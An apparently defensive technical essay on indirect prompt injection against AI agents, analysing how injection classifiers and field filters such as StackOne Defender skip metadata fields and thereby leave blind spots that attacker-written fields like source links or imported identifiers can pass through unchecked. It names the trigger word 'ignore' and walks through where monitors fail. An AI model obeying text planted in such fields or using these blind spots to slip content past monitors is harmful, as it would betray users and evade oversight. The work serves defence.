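# Data fields that prompt-injection filters skip and language models still read

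## How an agent's data reaches the model and the filter

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker plants instructions in data that the model will later receive, such as an email, a web page or a customer database entry, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's request. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, only the ability to write something it will process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model may treat that line as part of its instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* treats the two as separate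 threats, because in the indirect case the user is trustworthy and the third-party content is the problem.

The attack matters most for agents, which are models that call outside services and act on the results. A common defence is an injection classifier, a small model that scores text for how likely it is to contain an injection. Classifiers take time and raise false alarms, so some products, including StackOne's software for connecting agents to business applications, first use a field filter to remove identifiers, timestamps and other metadata from what the classifier scores. If the language model still receives the removed data, an attacker who can write to those fields may be able to get an injection past the classifier.

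### What a tool result is

To fetch data, a language model produces a request that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software carries out the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to outside services, describes the steps. The model selects a tool, and the client, which is the application around the model, calls the server that offers it. The server returns a tool result to the client, which passes it to the model.

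A tool result can hold text, images, audio, links and structured records in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. One sample tool in the specification returns the weather as three fields (temperature, conditions and humidity), and another returns a list of users, each with an identifier, a name and an email address. The specification recommends that a tool returning a structured record also return it as plain text for older clients. One result may therefore carry the same data twice, and a monitor and a model may read different copies. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that clients validate results before passing them on.

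The client determines what the model receives. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that when developers run their own tools, their code executes the tool and then writes the result into a block of the next message to the model. That code can copy the whole record into the block, leave fields out, or write a summary instead. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a typical agent in which the software appends each result to the model's context, the text available to the model when it produces its next output.

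### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. They carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the fix, a new system that was standard by the 1980s. It sent the control signals over a separate channel, so whistling no longer operated the switch. Databases have a comparable fix in the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's value to the database engine separately. David C points out that the engine then cannot interpret the value as a command, whatever the value contains.

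Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool results all end up in a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), which the same layers of the network process. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) show in *ASIDE* that the first layer of a standard model turns a given token into the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. The model has to work out from context which of the two it is reading. Developers can help by putting markers around the untrusted text or adding a sentence that warns against following it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as good engineering practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

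Changing the architecture seems to reduce the confusion between data and instructions, though many attacks still succeed. Zverev and colleagues rotated the numbers for every data token by a fixed angle, so that data and instructions are represented differently from the start. They then trained several small open models in the ordinary way, with no examples of attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections planted in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

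The leading commercial models now resist most injections. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed against Claude Opus 5 (2026) in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. But a 2% success rate is still worrying for an agent that handles thousands of records written by strangers, and many agents run on smaller models. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

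An injection can be present without succeeding. Gupta and Tembey gave two open models 2,000 attacks each, including some they had strengthened after a first failure. One model followed 800 of them and the other 569. An injection classifier should typically flag a planted instruction whether or not the model would have obeyed it. Text that the classifier misses reaches the model, but the attack succeeds only if the model then follows the instruction.

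### Where the classifier sits, and how it errs

The classifier usually sits between the tool and the model. Anthropic recommends that developers run the tool, ask a small model whether the raw output contains an attempt to redirect the assistant, and pass the output to the main model only if the answer is no. Otherwise, the main model gets an error message or a stripped summary. In the deployments Liu describes, the system either drops a flagged result or pauses the task until a human has looked at it.

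A filter can use fixed rules or a trained model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes rule-based detectors that search for known attack wording. They are fast and precise but miss paraphrased attacks. Trained classifiers catch more paraphrased attacks but also flag more harmless text, especially text about prompt injection. Both kinds can check only the text they are given.

A classifier typically returns a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a decision threshold, often 0.5, and the software flags everything that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real injections that it flags.

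Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool results in a month, and 10 of them contain an injection. At some threshold, the classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 injections but also flags about 100 harmless results, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. The operator then raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1%. This reduces the false alarms to about 10, but it also lowers the detection rate, say to 60%, so 4 injections get through instead of 1.

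Because harmless results vastly outnumber injected ones, even a small false-positive rate causes many false alarms. The risk of stopping a harmless task also grows with the number of tool results it needs. If each task needs ten results and one flag stops it, a false-positive rate of 1% stops about 10% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, assuming independent errors).

Real classifiers can be much worse than the one in this example. Liu tested PIGuard, an open classifier, on tool results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught roughly three quarters of the injections and flagged a fifth of the harmless results. When Liu moved the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injections. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to one harmless result, a message confirming a password change.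 False alarms like this give vendors a reason to keep some of this material away from the classifier altogether.

### The inspected view, the delivered view and the blind spot

Three sets of data make it possible to say when that is safe. The inspected view, I, is the part of the data that at least one monitor examines. The delivered view, D, is the part that enters the language model's input. The outsider-writable data, W, is everything whose content someone outside the organisation can determine. The blind spot, B, is what an outsider can write and the model receives, but no monitor inspects:

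B = (D ∩ W) \ I

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", and the backslash means "leaving out". In the screening setup Anthropic recommends, the classifier gets the whole raw output and the model gets the same output or less, so D lies inside I and B is empty. A field filter makes I smaller. If the application leaves D unchanged, the model can then read data that the classifier doesn't get. Designers of network monitors faced a similar problem long before language models existed.

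Skipping a field is therefore harmless in two cases, when the application also withholds the field from the model (so it lies outside D) or when no outsider can write to it (so it lies outside W). A field filter that skips only such fields saves time and avoids false alarms without reducing coverage.

A blind spot, where a filter never receives the content, differs from a missed detection, where it receives the content and lets it pass. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how much credit a guard model deserves for the refusals of the system around it, makes this distinction. Two of the guards in that paper accept only text, and the test software removed images before calling them, so their failure to block the images came from the interface and isn't evidence of how well they classify content. Likewise, a classifier's detection rate on a skipped field is zero at every threshold, however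 well it scores on a benchmark, and retraining it would not change that. Under the definition of I, a field counts as inspected even if the monitor that reads it performs poorly.

I can also be smaller than the field filter's settings suggest. Most of the classifiers in Liu's study accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens, and for most of them the documented set-up cuts off anything longer. The rest of a long record is then left out of I, even though nobody chose to skip it. In the documented set-up for a few classifiers, the operator avoids this by splitting long inputs into segments and scoring each one.

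W is the hardest set to establish, because a field's name is a poor guide to who wrote its content. Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*, by a company that sells protection for web applications, notes that its own tools return the paths and headers of web requests. The sender of a request writes both, although engineers regard them as technical metadata. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found that about 70% of the injections it collected from the web were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments, headers and metadata. Few of these injections worked when the researchers tested them on 13 models. Compliance reached at most 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The study shows that people already place instructions for machines where human readers don't see them, but it is weak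 evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### One record with six fields

A bakery supplier, for example, keeps its customer records in a database. New customers fill in a form on the supplier's website, and an agent later looks up their records to help the sales staff. A field filter passes only the name and the notes from each record to a classifier, which screens them.

| Field | Content | Outsider can write | Model receives | Monitor inspects |
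|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 48213 | No | Yes | No |
| Creation date | 14 March 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Owner | Dana Ruiz | No | Yes | No |
| Name | Orchard Street Bakery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notes | Prefers delivery before nine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source link | Address of a trade fair's web page | Yes | Yes | No |

The database assigns the identifier and the date, and a manager picks the owner (the employee responsible for the customer) from a list of staff. These three fields reach the model without inspection, but outsiders cannot write to them. The customer types the name and the notes, and the classifier scores both. The customer's browser supplies the source link, which records the page that led the customer to the form. The source link is the only field that an outsider can control and that reaches the model without inspection.

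Changing any one of the three entries in that last row closes the gap. The supplier can have its software remove the link before building the tool result, but then the agent can no longer answer questions about where a customer came from. It can replace the link with a campaign from its own short list, so that an outsider may influence which campaign appears but can no longer write the text. Or it can have the classifier score the link too and accept any false alarms that result.

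A change can also add a field to the blind spot. Say the supplier buys a competitor's business and imports its customer records, whose identifiers are account names that the customers chose. The "outsider can write" entry in the first row becomes "yes", and the identifier joins the blind spot, although nobody has changed the field filter, the classifier or the agent. Withholding the identifier from the model is hardly practical, because the agent needs it to update the right record. The Model Context Protocol specification relies on this use of identifiers. In its example of an online shop, a tool creates a shopping basket and returns the basket's identifier, which the model must supply each time it adds an item.

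## Why injection classifiers raise false alarms on structured data

Business software contains many short labels that read like commands. Dingeto, in *Detection Isn't the Hard Part*, describes how an early version of StackOne's classifier flagged "restrictAbsenceEdit", a setting in a personnel system, and "Delete Test Field", a label in an administrator's settings. The classifier had learned to associate imperative phrases with attacks, and its training data had no harmless examples of such phrases. Dingeto reports that identifiers and timestamps also get erratic scores because they look unusual, even though they contain no commands. StackOne's documentation recommends skipping such metadata "to reduce latency and false positives".

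Single words cause some of the false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the PIGuard classifier, found that two leading classifiers had learned to flag text because it contained trigger words such as "ignore". Both flagged a harmless sentence containing that word. PIGuard's developers tried to correct this, but they worked with ordinary sentences, while an agent mostly receives records, lists and confirmations.

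The benchmark paper *AgentDojo* (2024) provided early evidence that classifiers do badly on structured data. It ran a classifier from the security company ProtectAI on every tool result and stopped the agent whenever the classifier flagged one. False positives were so frequent that the agent completed significantly fewer tasks, even with no attack present.

### Counting false alarms on harmless tool results

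Counting false alarms requires tool results that are certain to be harmless. AgentDojo publishes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, and so does *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran those calls without an attack or a language model and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 results from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

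To get injected results, Liu planted published attacks in the simulated data, repeated the same calls and counted any result that differed from its clean counterpart as injected. Liu had first tried the simpler method of searching for the attack's wording, but AgentDojo splits long text across lines when it writes out a record, so the search missed every copy of one common attack and labelled those results harmless.

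Liu then scored the results with fifteen classifiers, all free to download, though some require accepting a licence. Two general-purpose language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters served as judges. Each judge received the user's request and the tool result, and had to decide whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

The table gives false-positive rates for nine of the fifteen classifiers at their default thresholds. A task counts as stopped if the classifier flags any of its results. The ordinary text consists of 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages.

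| Classifier | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
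| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

False-alarm rates on structured data range from zero to over 90%, and a classifier's record on ordinary text poorly predicts them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, but two thirds of the τ-bench results. The flagged results contained no instructions.

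Classifiers with high false-positive rates on one agent benchmark usually had high rates on the other. Liu measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated, and found a value of 0.67. Operators can therefore learn something about a classifier from other people's records, although Prismor's jump from 6.5% to 46.2% is a reason to test it on their own.

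Skipping material that no outsider can write would be safe, but Liu doesn't report whether the false alarms are concentrated there. The published counts allow a rough answer for AgentDojo. Of the 339 results, 144 change when an attacker plants text in the simulated data, and 195 stay the same. PIGuard flagged 20.0% of the 195 and 29.5% of all 339, so it must have flagged about 42% of the clean versions of the other 144. The same calculation for ProtectAI v2 gives about 44%. For both classifiers, more than half of the false alarms came from results that an outsider can write to. Other fields in the same results may have caused those alarms, but these figures don't show that skipping only the safe fields would remove most of them.

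Training on agent data seems to reduce false alarms, though it doesn't explain all the differences between classifiers. Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and it raised almost no false alarms. Sheltron's developers also used agent data, yet it flagged one AgentDojo result in ten. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models raised hardly any false alarms, although their documentation doesn't mention agent data. *WARD* (2026) found a similar spread among classifiers for web agents. Two existing models flagged 7% and 13% of harmless steps, while WARD's own models flagged about 0.3%. Classifiers of this sort don't have to have a high false-positive rate, so operators have alternatives to a field filter.

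### Detection when false alarms are rare

An operator can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier then catches fewer injections. To measure this loss, Liu set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless results, then counted the injections it still caught. The third dataset in this comparison was BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

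| Classifier or judge | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
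| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen classifiers on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Kendall's tau was 0.01 between the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings, and only 0.28 between the rankings on the two agent benchmarks. A team that chose the top scorer on BIPIA would have picked a classifier that is nearly useless on AgentDojo's records at this false-positive rate.

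PIGuard's published training data explains much of this. It contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with and without attacks. Liu's BIPIA test used only attacks absent from that data, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text. The training data also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than text inside a record. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench results containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks make a small comparison group, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped once the surrounding text was different. Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs.

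The judges did reasonably well without any special training, but worse than the best dedicated classifiers, and running a model of that size on every tool result is expensive. They also did poorly on BIPIA attacks that request an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of those at the 1% setting, Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 39%, and nothing else caught more than 20%. Liu tried only one prompt for the judges, a question about actions, so a different question might work better.

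These detection rates are probably too high. The attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular classifier would get more through. Liu also set each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using the same harmless results as the test, whereas an operator has to set it in advance. On AgentDojo, the threshold depends on very few records because the 585 harmless results are the same 195 counted once for each of three attack templates. Only one or two distinct records can score above the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a single unusual record can change the detection rate substantially. The 95% interval for the Llama judge on AgentDojo runs from 27% to 75%. PIGuard's runs from 0% to 4.4%, so chance does not explain its poor result.

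The tools were also simulated, and their records were tidier than those real services return. Liu tested no closed commercial classifiers, and StackOne's was not among the fifteen. I expect the absolute rates to differ in a real deployment. The wide spread between classifiers should carry over better, since it appeared on two benchmarks with different authors, subject matter and record formats.

### What happened when Liu removed the field names

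AgentDojo's records are in YAML, a text format in which each line typically holds a key (the field's name) and a value (its content). In the bakery supplier's database, "name" would be a key and "Orchard Street Bakery" its value. Liu gave PIGuard only the values from the AgentDojo results. PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold changed little, from 73.1% to 74.3%.

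Other format changes had effects at least as large. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the harmless passages from software documentation, but 5.6% after Liu removed the markup for tables, badges and links. Sheltron accepts a label stating where a text came from. When Liu changed that label from "other" to "tool result" without changing the text, Sheltron flagged 10.6% of the harmless AgentDojo results instead of 28.6%, and its false-positive rate on τ-bench fell to 4.4%, compared with 85.6% under the old label. But adding the user's request, a use that Sheltron's documentation doesn't cover, raised the τ-bench rate from 4.4% to 69.7%.

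The YAML result supports part of the case for field filters. It shows that text surrounding the content can push a harmless record's score over the threshold, and that giving the classifier less of this text can bring the score back under. But PIGuard still received every value after the keys were removed, including every planted instruction, which is presumably why its detection rate held steady. A field filter instead withholds values, such as the address in the source link of the bakery's record. Liu didn't test that, so the study can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a field filter would prevent or how many attacks it would let past.

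Keys are usually safe to remove from the classifier's copy because developers write them. Web requests are one exception, since the sender can choose the names of headers as well as their contents. If an application removed those names from the classifier's copy but left them in the model's, it would create a small blind spot.

Removing the keys cleared about 26 of the 39 distinct harmless records that PIGuard had been flagging at its default threshold, but it did not make PIGuard much better at telling injections from harmless records. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo injections, compared with 2.1% before. The highest-scoring harmless records determine the threshold at that rate, and a few of them still scored above nearly all the injections. ProtectAI v2 improved more at the same rate, from 0.5% to 13.2%.

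### False alarms over a task with 20 tool results

If a classifier has a false-positive rate of p and its errors are independent, a task with n harmless results has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. The table applies this formula to 20 results, using the rates Dingeto gives for StackOne's early classifier, a retrained version, and the retrained version with a field filter in front.

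| False-positive rate per result | Chance of no false alarm in 20 results | Tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23 | about 77% |
| 1.7% | 0.983²⁰ ≈ 0.71 | about 29% |
| 0.2% | 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96 | about 4% |

Twenty tool results per task is normal for current agents. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of 14.7 tool calls per routine task for GPT-6 Astra and 23.8 for Claude Opus 5 in their benchmark, *Beyond Task Success*. Several open-weight models made more than 30. AgentDojo's tasks need only three or four calls each, so its figures understate how often the same classifiers would stop longer tasks.

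Assuming that false alarms are independent somewhat overestimates how many harmless tasks a classifier will stop. AgentDojo has about 3.5 results per task, and at that length the formula predicts that PIGuard would stop 71% of harmless tasks. In Liu's test it stopped 60%. For ProtectAI v2 the formula also predicts 71%, and the actual figure was 69%. The gap arises partly because tasks vary in length and partly because false alarms cluster. If a classifier flags one label in a customer record, it will probably flag that label every time an agent fetches a record of that type, so some tasks fail repeatedly while others never fail.

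The share of tasks with a false alarm could be much lower than 77% if the errors cluster in the same tasks. In the extreme case, where a task with any false alarm has all its results flagged, a 7% rate would affect only 7% of tasks. At the lowest rate, 0.2% per result, no more than 4% of tasks with 20 results can have a false alarm, however the errors are distributed.

To keep false alarms out of 95% of harmless 20-result tasks, a classifier can wrongly flag no more than about 0.26% of results, or one in 390. At the 1% rate Liu used to compare detection, false alarms would stop about 18% of such tasks. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard of 0.1%, at which they would stop about 2%. Its classifier caught 65.3% of injections at that rate, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier classifier. The study excluded tool calls, so its detection figures may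 not apply to structured records.

Attacks are also rare, so false alerts can far outnumber true ones. This adds to the pressure to reduce alerts, because staff have to check them. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that examine the record of a finished session instead of individual results. With 2% of sessions under attack, one detector with respectable overall scores raised about twelve false alerts for every true one.

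Only the smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on either of Liu's agent benchmarks. With zero false alarms in 339 AgentDojo results, its true rate could still be almost 1%, and at the 1% setting it missed about four injections in ten. An operator who wants better detection may have to accept a classifier that raises more false alarms, which a field filter can reduce with little overhead.

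How a false alarm affects a task depends on what the application does next. Liu counts any flag as a stopped task. But a false alarm has no immediate effect if the application only logs it, and an application that passes on a cleaned-up summary may still finish the task.

Skipping metadata cannot prevent a common type of false alarm, in which a classifier flags instructions that the agent needs to follow. Web pages and emails often contain such instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. *AlignSentinel* (2026) notes that earlier detectors aim to classify any input containing an instruction as malicious. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one helpful instruction in each of 60 tasks. In its tests with no attack present, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a classifier, 10% when PIGuard screened the tool results, and none with ProtectAI's classifier.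 *ActGuard* (2026) reports a similar drop on the same tasks with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Prompt Guard 2 caused no such loss, but it let through more than a quarter of the attacks on GPT-4o. The helpful instructions in these tasks are part of the content the agent has to read, so they would still reach the classifier if a filter dropped identifiers and dates.

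## How field filters decide what to skip

StackOne Defender scans the data that business applications return to an agent, and its field filter is unusually well documented. StackOne runs Defender inside its hosted service and publishes it as an open-source package for JavaScript and Python. Both the hosted and open-source forms contain a pattern scan and a classifier. The field filter, which StackOne calls the Semantic Field Extractor, determines what the classifier receives. StackOne's README for version 0.7.1 of the Python package is the most precise public account of how these parts work together.

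### One record's path through Defender

Suppose the bakery supplier's agent looks up Orchard Street Bakery, and Defender checks the record before the model receives it. Defender's pattern scan takes about a millisecond. It removes known attack phrases and labels that imitate system messages, and looks for suspicious encodings. But it covers only strings stored under keys that StackOne considers risky. For customer-database tools, these keys are "name", "description", "notes" and "content", so the scan would cover the bakery's name and notes. By default it skips keys such as "id", "url" and "created_at".

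The field filter makes a separate copy of the record for the classifier and decides whether to include each string. It should keep the name, notes and owner, and drop the identifier and creation date. It would probably drop the source link too, since StackOne has listed URLs among the fields it skips.

The classifier's software splits each remaining string into sentences, then packs the sentences into chunks that fit the model. Dingeto explains these choices in *Training a 22MB Prompt Injection Classifier*. Scoring each string separately prevents harmless metadata from diluting an injection in an email body. Packing sentences together gives the classifier some context, because an instruction that builds over several sentences scores lower when the classifier processes each sentence alone. The software runs all the chunks through the model in one batch, since a list with a thousand fields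 would otherwise need a thousand calls. Each string then gets the score of its highest-scoring chunk.

Defender next lowers the record's score if only a few strings look suspicious, a step Dingeto calls density adjustment. A harmless form question such as "Please select your highest level of education" can score high by itself. Defender reduces the record's score considerably if that question is the only suspicious string out of fifty, but hardly changes it if ten of the fifty look suspicious. Dingeto doesn't give the formula for the adjustment.

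Density adjustment relies on Dingeto's claim that real injections raise the scores of several strings. I doubt this holds for many business records, where an outsider may control only one or two fields. The complete system scored 81.0 on AgentShield, a benchmark of 537 attacks and harmless requests, and the classifier alone scored higher. Dingeto attributes the gap to the pipeline as a whole, so the share due to density adjustment is unknown.

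The field filter may weaken the adjustment. If it drops 45% of a fifty-string record, one suspicious string is one of about 28 instead of one of 50, so Defender should reduce its score less. This would help catch injections in the remaining fields, but it would also raise the scores of harmless outliers. This reasoning assumes that Defender counts strings after filtering, which seems likely because the classifier's software extracts them from the filtered copy.

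Version 0.7 gave the classifier a second score. The main score estimates whether the text looks like an injection, and the second estimates whether it is a legitimate instruction to a person, such as "Forward this email to my CFO". According to StackOne's *The Leading Prompt Injection Defense*, Defender blocks a result only if the main score is at least 0.50 and the second is below 0.64. Dingeto's account of density adjustment predates this change, and the 0.7.1 README doesn't mention the adjustment, so the current version may handle isolated strings differently.

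Defender finally returns a verdict, a risk level and a sanitised copy of the record. In the package, the verdict can be negative only if the developer has turned on blocking.

### What the filter drops, and why

The Semantic Field Extractor is a FastText model, a simple, very fast text classifier. It is about 0.7 MB, roughly a thirtieth the size of the classifier it supports. Dingeto explains that it classifies a string by its shape and type, regardless of which application the string came from. It drops UUIDs (long identifiers in a standard format), timestamps, version numbers, other identifier-like strings, and opaque tokens (random-looking strings that software uses as references or credentials). StackOne's product page also lists hashes and enum codes (labels from a fixed list), and the August 2026 edition of StackOne's *Defender* adds URLs to the list.

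A filter that checks the shape of a value can handle applications its developers have never seen, because a UUID looks the same in a well-known personnel system as in a customer's own software. The classifier has more trouble with unfamiliar applications because it learned what harmless business data looks like from particular examples.

Dingeto drops these strings because their scores are erratic and because they "aren't realistic injection vectors". The second reason is a good one for a server-generated UUID, since no outsider chose it and its 32 hexadecimal digits leave no room for a readable sentence. It is weaker for URLs, which can contain ordinary words. A string's format doesn't show who wrote it, and outsiders often supply URLs, as with the source link in the bakery's record.

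The filter is also a trained model, so it will sometimes misclassify a string. If it keeps an identifier by mistake, the classifier scores an extra string and may raise a false alarm. If it drops ordinary text by mistake, the classifier never scores that text. StackOne has published no error rate for the filter itself.

If the filter's model is missing or can't run, StackOne's Defender sends the whole record to the classifier, which is the safer way to handle that failure. The README calls this failing open. In security, that term usually means letting traffic through unchecked, but here it means the classifier checks more of the record than it normally would.

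Operators of the package can see which fields the filter dropped, because each result lists them. Customers of the hosted service may not have this list. StackOne's *Tool Defense*, a July 2026 guide for developers who call the service from their own code, describes a result format that includes the fields Defender sanitised but not the ones the filter dropped.

### How much the filter helps

StackOne tested the filter on 940 harmless payloads from its connections to personnel, recruitment and customer-database systems. Version 0.6.3 dropped about 45% of the fields. The company later published new figures for the same number of payloads.

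| Measurement | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, version 0.6.3 | about 1.7% | about 0.2% |
| Mean latency, version 0.6.3 | about 83 ms | about 45 ms |
| False-positive rate, newer figures | 0.96% (9 of 940) | 0.32% (3 of 940) |
| Latency, newer figures | 15.2 ms | 11.4 ms |

The filter matters less than it used to. At the older rates, it prevented about 14 false alarms, reducing them from about 16 to 2. In the newer figures, it prevents 6. It also saves less time, about 4 milliseconds per payload compared with about 38 before, although StackOne doesn't say whether it used the same hardware. A call to a business application typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, so few users would notice a difference of 4.

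Reducing false alarms from 9 to 3 in 940 payloads can still matter for a long task. Over 20 tool results, again assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from about 18% to 6%. These estimates are rough because they depend on so few false alarms. With 3 in 940, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.07% and 0.93%.

The payloads also came from StackOne's own connections, and the company trained the classifier on harmless data of the same kind. On two outside datasets, with the filter on, Dingeto reports false-positive rates of about 0.9% for ToolACE, a set of business API responses, and 0.1% for a set of conversations, and notes that the filter made little difference to either. Conversations contain few identifiers to drop. ToolACE is the better test because its data resembles what an agent receives, and the filter's ability to recognise unfamiliar identifiers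 seems to have helped little there.

All 940 payloads were harmless, so the comparison doesn't measure missed attacks. StackOne hasn't published how many attacks Defender misses with the filter on and off. It does report that Defender has an F1 score of 0.94 on each of two sets of attacks, one consisting of tool responses with hidden injections. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. But StackOne doesn't say whether the filter was on, and one overall score can't show what the filter changed.

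Even a test that compares detection rates with the filter on and off could miss the problem. If the testers put every injection in the body of an email, the filter would keep all of them and the two rates would be almost identical. The test would have to include injections in other fields that outsiders can write to, and count the ones the filter dropped.

### Whether the model receives the dropped fields

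According to the package's README, the filter's decisions leave the sanitised copy unchanged, and dropped fields are "not removed" from it. StackOne's sample code passes this copy to the model. The source link in the bakery's record would therefore be a blind spot, because neither the classifier nor the default pattern scan would have examined it.

The hosted service has three protection modes. Monitor, the default, passes the result to the agent unchanged, according to StackOne's December 2026 documentation. Sanitize removes high-risk content. Block refuses results with a high or critical risk level and sanitises the rest. StackOne doesn't document any mode that removes a field because the filter skipped it.

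Monitor mode delivers even the content that Defender flags, so skipping a field doesn't change what the model receives. But the logs will contain no classifier score for that field, and staff may be using them to decide whether to turn on blocking, as StackOne recommends. In Sanitize and Block modes, skipping a field can determine whether an injection reaches the model.

The hosted service also offers an optional language-model review called a Deep Scan. The default scan mode, Light, doesn't use it. In Hybrid, a result gets a Deep Scan if the ordinary checks find it suspicious enough. The classifier scores only the filtered copy, so text in a dropped field can't raise that score. In Deep, every result gets the review. StackOne says the language model reviews "the response", but doesn't specify whether this includes the dropped fields. If it does, Deep mode examines them, using an extra model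 call for each result. Otherwise, changing the scan mode won't get those fields checked.

| Component | Hosted service, new projects | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scan | On | On |
| Classifier | On | On, though the Python version needs an extra component |
| Field filter | On | Off |
| Language-model review | Off | Not included |
| Blocking | Off | Off |

The August documentation describes the hosted setting for the field filter and recommends leaving it on. The December edition still describes the classifier as scoring the filtered data. Older hosted projects start with Defender off. A developer can also override the project's settings in code, so the settings page doesn't always show what Defender is doing.

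In the May 2026 edition of StackOne's *Defender*, the classifier ran only when the pattern scan had found suspicious fields, so it would have skipped any record without them. By August, both checks ran on every result within the size limits, so earlier documentation doesn't accurately describe the current product.

### Skipping by field name

Defender's pattern scan decides which fields to read by their names. Developers can make the classifier do the same by giving it a list of keys, so that it scores only the strings under those keys. It has no such list by default. Selecting by name is more predictable than selecting by shape, because the same key always gets the same treatment. But if an application starts storing customers' comments under a new key, a classifier with a list won't score them until someone adds that key.

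Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, has an integration with Defender that relies more heavily on field names. According to Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender*, the default installation includes only the pattern scan, which covers common text fields and single-string results. To check text in other fields, the developer has to install and enable the classifier. The integration creates Defender with the package's defaults, so presumably the field filter stays off and the classifier scores every string value.

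The integration never checks mapping keys, even with the classifier on. This is a small gap in ordinary records, but a larger one in records that use outsiders' text as keys, such as votes stored under the names that voters typed in.

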